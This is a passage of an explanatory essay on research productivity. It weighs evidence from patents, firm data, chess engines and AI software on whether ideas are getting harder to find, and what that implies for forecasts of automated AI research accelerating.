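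Bloom and colleagues treat each extra year of life as equally valuable, so they measure gains in years rather than percentages. They point out that life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line, while income grows exponentially. Since 1840, women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest at the time has risen by 2.4 years per decade. They therefore use constant gains in years as their benchmark for medicine, as they use constant percentage growth for chips.

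The missing unit makes it impossible to compare medicine with other fields, but it matters less when comparing medicine across periods. If every new drug raises A by the same percentage, an error in that percentage changes the early and late estimates of β in the same proportion, so their ratio is still correct. The ratio would be wrong if the average drug became less important over time, as may have happened when companies turned to rare diseases.

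Between 2007 and 2014, drugs per researcher more than doubled while the stock of medicines kept growing, so β is negative under every definition of the unit in the table. Old discoveries are unlikely to have suddenly begun making new ones that much easier. It is more plausible that θ rose or that the average drug became less important.

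## Patents and firms

Patents give economists a unit of output that is the same in every industry, which medical research lacks. Each patent also names its owner, so economists can match it with a firm's research budget and sales. Firm data provide thousands of observations a year, compared with one from national data, so it is easier to find the cause of a fall in research productivity.

The effect of existing knowledge (β) and a gradual change in opportunities (θ) look the same in national data, but they can differ in firm data because, in any one year, firms have different amounts of knowledge while facing the same general conditions. If the firms with more knowledge also get more from each researcher, a trend common to all firms cannot explain the difference.

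Firm data also separate two possible causes of declining research productivity. Researchers may be producing fewer ideas, or each idea may be adding less to output. TFP combines both effects in a single number.

### Listed firms since 1980

Bloom and colleagues followed publicly traded American firms from 1980 onwards. They measured output by the growth of a firm's sales, market value, employment or sales per worker. Research productivity fell by between 4% and 15% a year, depending on the sample and the output measure, although it rose at a minority of firms.

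These figures follow the method in Boeing and Hünermund (2020), *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, which divides each firm's average output growth in a decade by its average research effort. A firm must appear at least three times in a decade to be included. The method excludes 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. It also excludes any decade in which a firm's output shrank, on the assumption that something other than research caused the decline.

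This approach compares each firm with its own earlier years, so a start-up that grows into a large research spender, as Intel did, can appear to show falling research productivity. Each rate is also an average over two or more decades.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, object more fundamentally that Bloom and colleagues can match any data by choosing a new β for each sector or period, although the research equation treats β as constant. Researchers' productivity may instead have changed for other reasons, such as policy. Ideas may also add less to output than they used to, or regulation and market structure may have held growth back.

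### From research to patents

To separate these possibilities, Fort and colleagues linked US patents to confidential Census Bureau records of nearly all private American firms with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Their panel includes 85% to 89% of domestic patents. Listed firms account for only 63% at the start of the period and 55% at the end.

Among all firms in the government's research surveys, patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level, but among listed firms the ratio ended below its starting point. Meanwhile, manufacturers' share of patents fell from 78% in the late 1970s to 30% in the 2010s, while software companies, wholesalers and professional-services firms gained share. Studies limited to manufacturers or listed firms therefore miss a growing part of American invention.

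Next, Fort and colleagues estimated how a firm's patents respond to its research:

log of expected patents = firm effect + period effect + η × log of research stock

A firm's research stock is its accumulated past research spending, depreciated by 15% a year. The elasticity η is the percentage rise in a firm's patents when its stock rises by 1%. The firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, so η reflects how patenting changes when the same firm does more research. The period effect captures changes that affected all firms at the same time.

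They repeated the exercise with two measures of quality. One counts citations from other firms' patents within five years, and the other counts breakthroughs, meaning patents that differ in wording from earlier patents but resemble later ones. The table gives η for all three measures and, for patents, the period effects relative to 1977–81.

| Period | η, patents | η, citations | η, breakthroughs | Period effect, patents |
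|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–81 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 1982–86 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.20 | −0.81 |
| 1987–91 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.27 | −1.25 |
| 1992–96 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.31 | −1.28 |
| 1997–2001 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.36 | −1.67 |
| 2002–06 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.37 | −2.16 |
| 2007–11 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.38 | −2.73 |
| 2012–16 | 0.51 | | | −3.33 |

The elasticity for patents rises in every period and nearly doubles overall. (The paper's main text gives 0.48 for the last period instead of 0.51.) If the first and last estimates are independent, they differ by about 2.7 standard errors, which is more than chance would usually produce. The increases for citations and breakthroughs are less certain. η for patents still rises, from 0.46 to 0.62, with firms' total payroll as a crude substitute for research spending.

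This is direct evidence that an exponent other than β has changed. η is the firm-level counterpart of the crowding exponent λ. The national λ may differ from η because it also includes duplication between firms. If the national λ had followed the same path as η while the returns ratio r stayed at 0.25, then β, which equals λ/r, would have risen from about 1.1 to 2.0. A stable ratio is therefore compatible with large changes in both exponents.

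The period effect of −3.33 implies 96% fewer patents from the same research, but only for a hypothetical firm whose research stock is one unit, far smaller than any real laboratory's. When η rises, the fitted line becomes steeper and pivots around the firms in the data, so its height at one unit drops.

In the table, the higher η and the lower period effect cancel out at a research stock of about a million units, which is $1 million if the unit is a dollar and $1 billion if it is a thousand dollars. Firms with a larger stock got more patents from the same stock in the 2010s than in the late 1970s, and firms with a smaller one got fewer.

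Fort and colleagues looked at the period effects in 18 combinations of sample, patent measure and research measure. They found a significant long-run decline in only two and concluded that there is no systematic evidence of ideas becoming scarcer. One of the two is the most conventional of the 18, the combination of patents and research spending shown in the table.

The nation's stock of ideas, A, is the same for every firm, so the period effects absorb its influence on new ideas, along with θ and any change in patent law. As a result, the regression cannot show whether β is zero, positive or changing, though it can track η over time.

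### More patents per researcher, but slower growth per researcher

Patents per researcher can rise even if ideas are getting harder to find. As with chips, each researcher can add more than before while research productivity falls, as long as β is between 0 and 1.

National patent data show both at once. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, report these average growth rates for the United States from 1968 to 2019:

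| | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Patents in force | 2.4% |
| New applications per researcher | 1.1% |
| New applications as a share of patents in force, per researcher | −1.3% |

If patents in force stand for A, the last row is the change in research productivity. Dividing its fall by the growth of A gives a β of about 0.5. If research input is measured as spending divided by wages instead of the number of researchers, β is about 0.7. On these figures, each researcher produces more patents than before, but not enough to keep the stock growing at a constant rate without extra researchers.

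Much of the dispute over whether ideas are getting harder to find is therefore about the benchmark. Bloom and colleagues ask whether a fixed research staff can sustain constant percentage growth, while Fort and colleagues ask whether a research dollar still buys as many patents as before. With a β of 0.5, a fixed staff cannot sustain that growth, but a research dollar does still buy as many patents.

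### From patents to growth

A patent contributes to economic growth only if someone uses it. Fort and colleagues therefore compared the growth of each firm's patent stock with the growth of its sales per worker over the same five years, controlling for the firm's size and age. Patent stock growth that was 10 percentage points faster was associated with growth in sales per worker that was 1.2 points faster in 1977–82 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–17.

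The table gives this link for each period. It also splits patenting firms' total sales growth into the parts that a related regression attributes to patents, employment and everything else. The total and its three parts are in percentage points over five years, and some don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| Period | Link from patents to sales per worker | Total sales growth | From patents | From employment | Everything else |
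|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | 0.12 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 0.47 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 0.29 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 0.23 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 0.44 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 0.35 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | 0.33 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 0.37 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Fort and colleagues call the link fairly steady. It has no downward trend, but it nearly doubled between 1992–97 and 1997–2002, a change far too large to be chance given standard errors of about 0.03. The link also may not be causal, since a firm growing for other reasons may file more patents.

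The slowdown appears mainly in the last column. Patents contributed one to four points in every period, while the contribution of everything else fell from strongly positive to slightly negative. The 19 points for 1987–92 are partly an artefact, because the Census Bureau added finance to its sales data in 1992, but the later decline does not depend on that period.

Fort and colleagues suggest, as one possible cause, that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. The largest firms' share of breakthroughs fell to 57% in the 1990s and recovered to 67% in the 2010s, and these firms may be able to keep rivals from using their discoveries. Another possibility is that sales have moved abroad, where the data would miss them because they cover only establishments in the United States.

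If ideas spread less easily, the change would appear in a TFP series as a lower θ or a higher β, even if inventors were as productive as ever. But the last column does not rule out rising difficulty. It includes the effect of the national stock of ideas on every firm's growth, so it would also turn negative if a larger stock left less for each new idea to improve.

The contribution of patents did not rise either, although research spending nearly tripled. Fort and colleagues explain that extra research raises the number of new patents but need not raise the growth rate of the patent stock. A β between 0 and 1 would have the same effect. But part of the reason is that their growth measure counts a firm's first patent as growth of 200%, so the firm's later growth has to be slower.

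### Research that makes rivals' products obsolete

Research can become more rewarding for each firm without speeding up national growth. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and measured research output by productivity instead of patents. They found that a 1% increase in a firm's research raised productivity by more in later years than in earlier ones, and that the return on an extra dollar of research had doubled since the 1970s.

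Ando and colleagues also argue that if research productivity at firms were falling by 8% to 10% a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, yet research spending has grown strongly. This argument is weakened by the fact that a growing market can make smaller improvements worth paying for, as it did for chips.

Firms should keep expanding research until its return falls to its cost, which depends on interest rates, taxes and how quickly knowledge loses its value. Interest rates and after-tax costs have fallen, so Ando and colleagues infer from the doubled return that knowledge must now become obsolete faster. For example, with interest at 5% and obsolescence at 15%, research has to return 20% a year. A return of 40% at the same interest rate would imply obsolescence of 35%.

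They attribute this to rivalry. When one company's new phone makes another's worthless, the first company profits from its research, but much of its gain is the second company's loss. If this became more common, returns to individual firms could rise while a given amount of research added less to national productivity. Estimates of β would then fall when based on firms' own sales and rise when based on TFP.

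### Existing knowledge or a common trend

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, come closest to separating β from θ. They estimated how much new knowledge American firms produce from their research labour and the existing stock of knowledge. The output of new knowledge rises with the stock, whereas fishing out predicts that it would fall. The year effects, which capture changes common to all firms, still decline after controlling for both inputs.

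Suppose a firm with twice its rival's knowledge produces 40% more new knowledge with the same staff. The feedback exponent φ is then about 0.5, and so is β. Now suppose both firms produce 3% less new knowledge each year, even though their staff and stock of knowledge have not changed. That decline must come from θ, because β only matters when the stock changes.

On this evidence, much of the fall in research productivity comes from worsening conditions for research in general, rather than from the accumulation of past discoveries. This matters for forecasting because θ can stop falling or recover. Klüppel and Knott offer preliminary evidence on what might have lowered it.

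They also find that the highest research productivity achieved by any firm has risen over time. If ideas were running out, even the most productive firm should be getting less from its research. This evidence is fragile, though, because a maximum tends to rise when more firms enter the sample.

The finding that knowledge output rises with the knowledge stock implies that φ is above zero, so β is below 1, but β can still be positive. The regression can also separate β from θ only for knowledge that differs between firms. The stock of shared knowledge is the same for every firm in a given year, so a regression cannot distinguish its effect from a year effect. If research gets harder as the world's total knowledge grows, some of the decline in the year effects is due to β.

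### Researchers and their equipment

A shortage of equipment could also make θ fall. Growiec and colleagues explain American patent applications with two inputs, researchers and research capital, which includes laboratories, computers and large instruments. Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort treats a dollar spent on a microscope the same as a dollar spent on salaries.

Growiec and colleagues find that researchers and equipment are poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between 0.7 and 0.8, which means that when researchers become 10% more expensive relative to equipment, laboratories use only 7% to 8% more equipment per researcher. With an elasticity below 1, a shortage of one input limits how much the other adds, so a university that hires more astronomers without building another telescope gets few extra discoveries.

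With equipment included, the productivity of research labour rises by a steady 1.1% a year, while the productivity of research capital moves in a wave:

| Period | Effect of capital productivity on growth in patent applications |
|---|---|
| To the early 1980s | Strongly negative |
| 1980s to 2000s | Rises sharply, turns positive |
| Since the 2000s | Falls back to about zero |

The rise coincides with the spread of computers and the internet, which universities and laboratories adopted early. Overall research efficiency also fluctuates around a constant average. It fell until the 1980s, rose until about 2010 and has fallen since. Growiec and colleagues report that the results largely hold when they replace patent applications with breakthrough patents or an adjusted measure of TFP. They suggest that the recent slowdown reflects a relative shortage of research capital.

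These data strongly support a changing θ. When Growiec and colleagues let the productivity of capital follow a wave instead of growing at a constant rate, the typical error in predicting patent applications fell by almost two-thirds. But the 52 years cover only about one full wave, so the pattern may never repeat.

Their equation also provides little information about β because it has no separate term for existing knowledge. The 1.1% yearly rise in labour productivity could come from better methods (θ) or from researchers building on a larger stock of ideas (β).

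### Whether a patent still means the same thing

All of these patent results assume that a patent in 2015 represents about as much new knowledge as one in 1980. But laws change, examiners become stricter or more lenient, and firms sometimes patent to block competitors rather than to protect an invention. American patent applications surged from the mid-1980s. Growiec and colleagues acknowledge that patents have grown faster than TFP, which could mean that the average patent is worth less or that firms have yet to commercialise many of their ideas.

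If patenting habits drifted so that firms filed 1% more patents each year for the same number of ideas, the drift would account for nearly all of the rise in applications per researcher, and β would be about 1 instead of 0.5. If the drift then stopped, the estimated β would jump even though research had not changed.

Fort and colleagues reply that their period effects absorb any legal change that affects all firms equally, so it should not distort η. They also exclude a firm's citations of its own patents, which may reflect attempts to block competitors. Citations per research dollar rose, then levelled off in the last decade of the data. Breakthroughs per research dollar surged during the computer and internet boom and then dropped, but ended above their starting level. Finally, if patents had become less valuable, their link with firm growth should have weakened, but it did not.

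These checks make it unlikely that trivial patents explain everything, but each has a weakness. As the number of patents grows, more of them can cite earlier ones, so citations can rise without any improvement in quality. The breakthrough measure subtracts each year's average, which would hide a decline that affected all patents alike. A patent can also raise its owner's sales merely by blocking a rival.

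The Minneapolis Fed's *When the disrupters lose their drive* reports that the economist Jane Olmstead-Rumsey measures a patent's quality by how much it adds to the company's stock-market value, and finds that the quality of American patents has declined. This is hard to reconcile with a stable or stronger link between patents and growth. Faster obsolescence could explain both, since investors will pay less for a good idea if they expect a rival to overtake it soon.

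Patents also miss ideas that firms keep secret. Fort and colleagues concede that these ideas may matter more for growth and may have become harder to find, even if patentable ones have not.

### German and Chinese firms

Boeing and Hünermund applied Bloom and colleagues' calculation to German firms from 1992 to 2017 and Chinese listed firms from 2001 to 2019. The table gives the average yearly changes from one decade to the next.

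| Output measure | Germany: effort | Germany: research productivity | China: effort | China: research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.8% | −7.8% | 21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | 2.8% | −7.0% | 24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | 1.5% | −2.4% | 21.0% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | 4.9% | −3.7% | | |
| Market value | | | 21.2% | −29.3% |

Research productivity falls by an average of 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% a year in China. The German data began with 64,902 firms, but few answered the voluntary survey for long enough, so each estimate uses between 230 and 1,317 of them. The German estimates also pool all the decades, so they cannot show whether the decline sped up or slowed down.

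The Chinese figures do differ between periods. Within the 2010s, research productivity fell by only 7.3% a year, which Boeing and Hünermund take as a sign that China is approaching the technological frontier. However, productivity tends to fall faster when research effort grows faster, and Chinese firms had been expanding research very quickly. On three of the four measures, the growth of effort accounts for more than 70% of the decline between the two decades.

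Some of that growth may reflect how research was recorded. The share of the Chinese firms doing research rose from 40% in the first decade to 91% in the second. Firms just setting up research departments would show very rapid growth because they started from a tiny base, and their measured productivity would fall sharply. Once most firms had such departments, the decline would slow without any change in β. Boeing and Hünermund give no separate figure for the growth of effort within the 2010s, so the slower decline is not enough to calculate β for that decade.

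## Software progress and forecasts of AI research

Forecasts of automated research apply the research equation used for the other fields, with A standing for the quality of AI software. They depend on the fact that better AI software can produce more AI researchers, whereas better corn does not produce more corn breeders.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider a company whose AI systems do all its research on a fixed stock of computers. If new software does the same work with half the computing, the company can run twice as many automated researchers, so research effort rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the research equation gives

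growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the software improves if the returns ratio r, or λ/β, is above one, and slows down if r is below one. For crops or chips, a somewhat higher β means somewhat slower growth, but for software it could make progress slow down instead of accelerate. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether β will stay constant.

### Computer chess

One of the best records of software progress comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. An Elo rating measures its playing strength from its results against other players. Erdil and colleagues convert gains in strength between 2013 and 2024 into gains in efficiency. If a new version needs half the computing time to play as well as an old one, efficiency has doubled.

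*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports an estimate of r for computer chess of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. With λ = 1, this implies a β of 1.2, with a 95% range of about 0.9 to 1.9. Automated chess programmers would therefore probably make slower and slower progress, but an r of one is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate.

The shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other gave an r nearly three times as high, which would have changed the forecast from fading progress to rapid acceleration. Several estimates for AI software use the same shortcut, so they could be misleading too.

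### The jump of 2020

Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added methods based on neural networks. This sudden rise in A looks more like the result of a single unusually valuable discovery than of a fall in β or a rise in θ, because those would increase the growth rate of A, and faster growth takes time to add up.

A model with a constant β can allow for such discoveries as noise. Erdil and colleagues describe random processes that combine a steady upward drift, small fluctuations and occasional jumps. If the shocks are normally distributed, a very large one is almost impossible, so the jump must have some other explanation. They also consider distributions in which extreme shocks are much more common, and under these a single big jump in eleven years needs no special explanation.

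The years after the jump are more informative. Suppose the neural networks doubled the program's efficiency overnight, β is 1.2 and research effort did not change. If θ also stayed the same, growth should have dropped to about 44% of its old rate, because the program was harder to improve once it was twice as efficient. If growth continued at its old rate, θ must have risen 2.3-fold. A lower β would become visible only later, if growth slowed unusually little over the next few doublings.

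Four years of data after one jump are too few to distinguish these cases. Outside evidence favours a rise in θ, or effort missing from the data, because neural networks came from a much larger field than chess programming. A count of people who work on chess programs therefore omits most of the research behind those programs.

### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, provide the main estimates for AI, covering computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each field and took the growth of A from earlier studies of how much the computing needed for a given level of performance falls each year.

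Those studies give one average growth rate for each field instead of a yearly series. Ho and Whitfill therefore had to assume that progress was steady, although they suspect that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, sped it up. They used Bayesian statistics to combine the averages with prior assumptions about plausible values.

They also used a second method to estimate r for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computing from 2022 to 2025. In natural logarithms, staff grew 0.85 a year (about 2.3-fold) and spending on computing grew 1.3 (about 3.7-fold). If computing has a weight of two-thirds, total effort grew about 1.15 a year. Software efficiency grew about 1.1 a year, so r is 0.96.

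The table compares these results with two others that use growth rates from AI companies. The ranges are 90% intervals for Ho and Whitfill and 95% intervals for the rest.

| Source | Field | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess, 2013–2024 | Work on chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
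| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, 2022–2025 | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Language models, recent years | Staff and computing | 1 | |
| *Efficiency vs Capability* | AI software, recent years | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The range for reinforcement learning is even wider, from 0.38 to 2.71. Only the papers-based estimate for language models has a range entirely above one, and the same authors' other method gives an estimate just below one for language models.

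Much of the disagreement comes from differing estimates of how fast A is growing. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives their r of 1. They also list published estimates of efficiency growth that range from 1.5-fold a year, for the initial training of small models, to tenfold, for all the methods used to build a model. If effort still tripled, r would be 0.37 and 2.1 respectively, and with λ = 1, β would be 2.7 and 0.48.

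### The origin of λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01

The supplement to Chan and colleagues' article gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 for use in forecasting. They calculated these values by averaging Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three fields, so the values do not describe any one field.

A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Crowding should make it less than twice as fast, and *Efficiency vs Capability* rules out any λ above 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves call such values unrealistic and hope that the ratio is more reliable.

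The ratio of the averages is 1.39. If λ is 1, this ratio implies a β of 0.72. In both cases, β would have to rise by 39% for acceleration to stop.

### Few years and no separate periods

No published work appears to estimate β and λ separately for earlier and later periods of AI software. Ho and Whitfill's method could not do so without better data, because a single average growth rate cannot show change over time. Cunningham and colleagues leave it to future work to measure the return to research when growth is not steady.

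The records are also short. The Stockfish series covers eleven years and the OpenAI figures cover three, compared with 43 years for chips and about eighty for American TFP. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, assembled data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024 but had only 27 yearly observations.

Short records would matter less if economists could measure A every year. If efficiency triples annually, its logarithm rises by 3.3 in three years, nearly three times as much as the logarithm of American TFP rose in eighty years. Such rapid growth should make a change in β easier to detect, but that advantage is lost when only an average growth rate is available.

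AI systems now do some of the research, which could also make β appear to change. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Staff counts miss this work, so they understate the growth of S and make β look too low.

The other concerns computing. Software efficiency improved while companies were training ever larger models, and some methods, such as the transformer (the design behind most language models), help large models much more than small ones. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates of r may therefore count gains that depended on more computing as software progress. If companies stopped expanding their computing, software progress could slow, and β would seem to jump because the historical estimate had been too low.

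### How much β would have to change

With λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, doubling A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months and find that progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

The next table repeats their calculation for other values of β, keeping λ at 1.40 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

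| β | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times faster | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 66% | 12 months | 13 months |
| 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 18 months |
| 1.20 | 87% | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 1.30 | 93% | 5 years | 2.8 years |
| 1.40 | 100% | Never | 3.8 years |
| 1.50 | 107% | Never | 5.2 years |
| 2.00 | 152% | Never | 46 years |

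The outcome changes at β = 1.40, but paths with β = 1.30 and β = 1.50 are similar for the first few doublings and diverge only later. The speed of acceleration also depends on λ, even when r is the same. With λ = 1 and β = 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the one before, and progress becomes ten times faster after 23 months instead of 17.

A 39% rise in β is not large by the standards of other fields. The apparent rise in β for chip density after 2010 was about 50%, and even that was too small to be good evidence of a break.

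The turning point depends on whether automated researchers also need more computers for their experiments. Whitfill and Wu derive the condition for explosive growth in three cases. The last column shows each condition for λ = 1.40 and a weight of two-thirds on computing.

| Can extra researchers replace experimental computing? | Condition for acceleration | Turning point for β |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | β below λ | 1.40 |
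| Partly (an elasticity of substitution of one) | β below one-third of λ | 0.47 |
| Poorly | β below 0 | 0 |

A β of 1.01 meets only the first condition. Whitfill and Wu tested which case applies and got opposite answers from the same 27 observations. When they measured computing directly, researchers and computing were easy substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. When they measured it by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that neither input can replace the other.

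Their data on research computing are especially weak because they assume a constant ratio of one-third of the computing used to train finished models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024. A different ratio would affect the elasticity only if it changed over time. At present, this uncertainty matters at least as much to the forecast as a possible drift in β.

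### Forecasts with fixed exponents

Chan and colleagues hold β fixed to calculate what would happen if r stayed at its estimated level. They do not expect r to stay there indefinitely, since software must eventually reach computational and physical limits. Taken literally, their equation gives infinite software quality after about 19 months.

*Efficiency vs Capability* also assumes that the exponents stay constant, however advanced the technology becomes. In its model, a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed number of computers and human researchers requires two conditions. AI must become efficient enough to supply more research labour, and it must learn new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work does not become a bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations. That percentage reflects uncertainty about six inputs, such as the rate of efficiency progress, but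 not the possibility that the exponents change.

Cunningham and colleagues let the exponents vary. They expect "growth spurts" that end when the parts of model training that AI cannot speed up become bottlenecks. In their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, they multiply r by the effect of better software on AI capabilities and by the effect of those capabilities on research effort.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. With r = 1, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%, based on a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's engineers. They consider that reported gain too high. If β rose by 39%, the required effect would rise to 21%. They also think the effect of each point is growing, so current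 progress could approach the threshold even while β rises.

### Forecasts with falling returns

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) assume that software efficiency can improve by at most 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI has automated AI research. Effective computing for training, which combines better software with more hardware, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this equals 6 to 16 years of progress at that pace. Returns to research have to fall as software approaches such a limit.

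The evidence for the limit is thin. Davidson and Houlden based it on interviews with people who guessed how far efficiency could improve, including how far it could exceed that of the human brain. They call these estimates especially speculative and describe the whole model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

Software progress can accelerate greatly before reaching a distant limit if returns stay high until software gets close to that limit. With β = 1.01, progress becomes ten times faster once efficiency has improved about 370-fold, far below even the lowest limit of a million-fold. The forecast therefore depends on how early returns begin to fall.

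Suppose β starts at 1.01 but rises by 0.05 with every doubling of A. After about eight doublings, or 19 months, β reaches 1.40. Progress is then 3.3 times as fast as at the start, and it slows down afterward. With a constant β, the same equation would have produced infinite growth by then.

Such a drift would be very hard to find in existing data. If efficiency tripled every year, β would have risen by only about 0.24 during the three years of the OpenAI figures. In the papers-based estimates, the range of β for language models is much wider, from about 0.4 to 1.3 with λ = 1.40.

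Forecasts can also fail because the research equation leaves out time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time.

In Chan and colleagues' calculation, software doubles about every two weeks by the time progress is ten times faster, but training a leading model can take three months or more. Companies might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving an existing model, though nobody knows how much improvement that allows. If waiting for training runs became the main constraint, extra researchers would add less and measured β would rise, even if good ideas were no harder to find.
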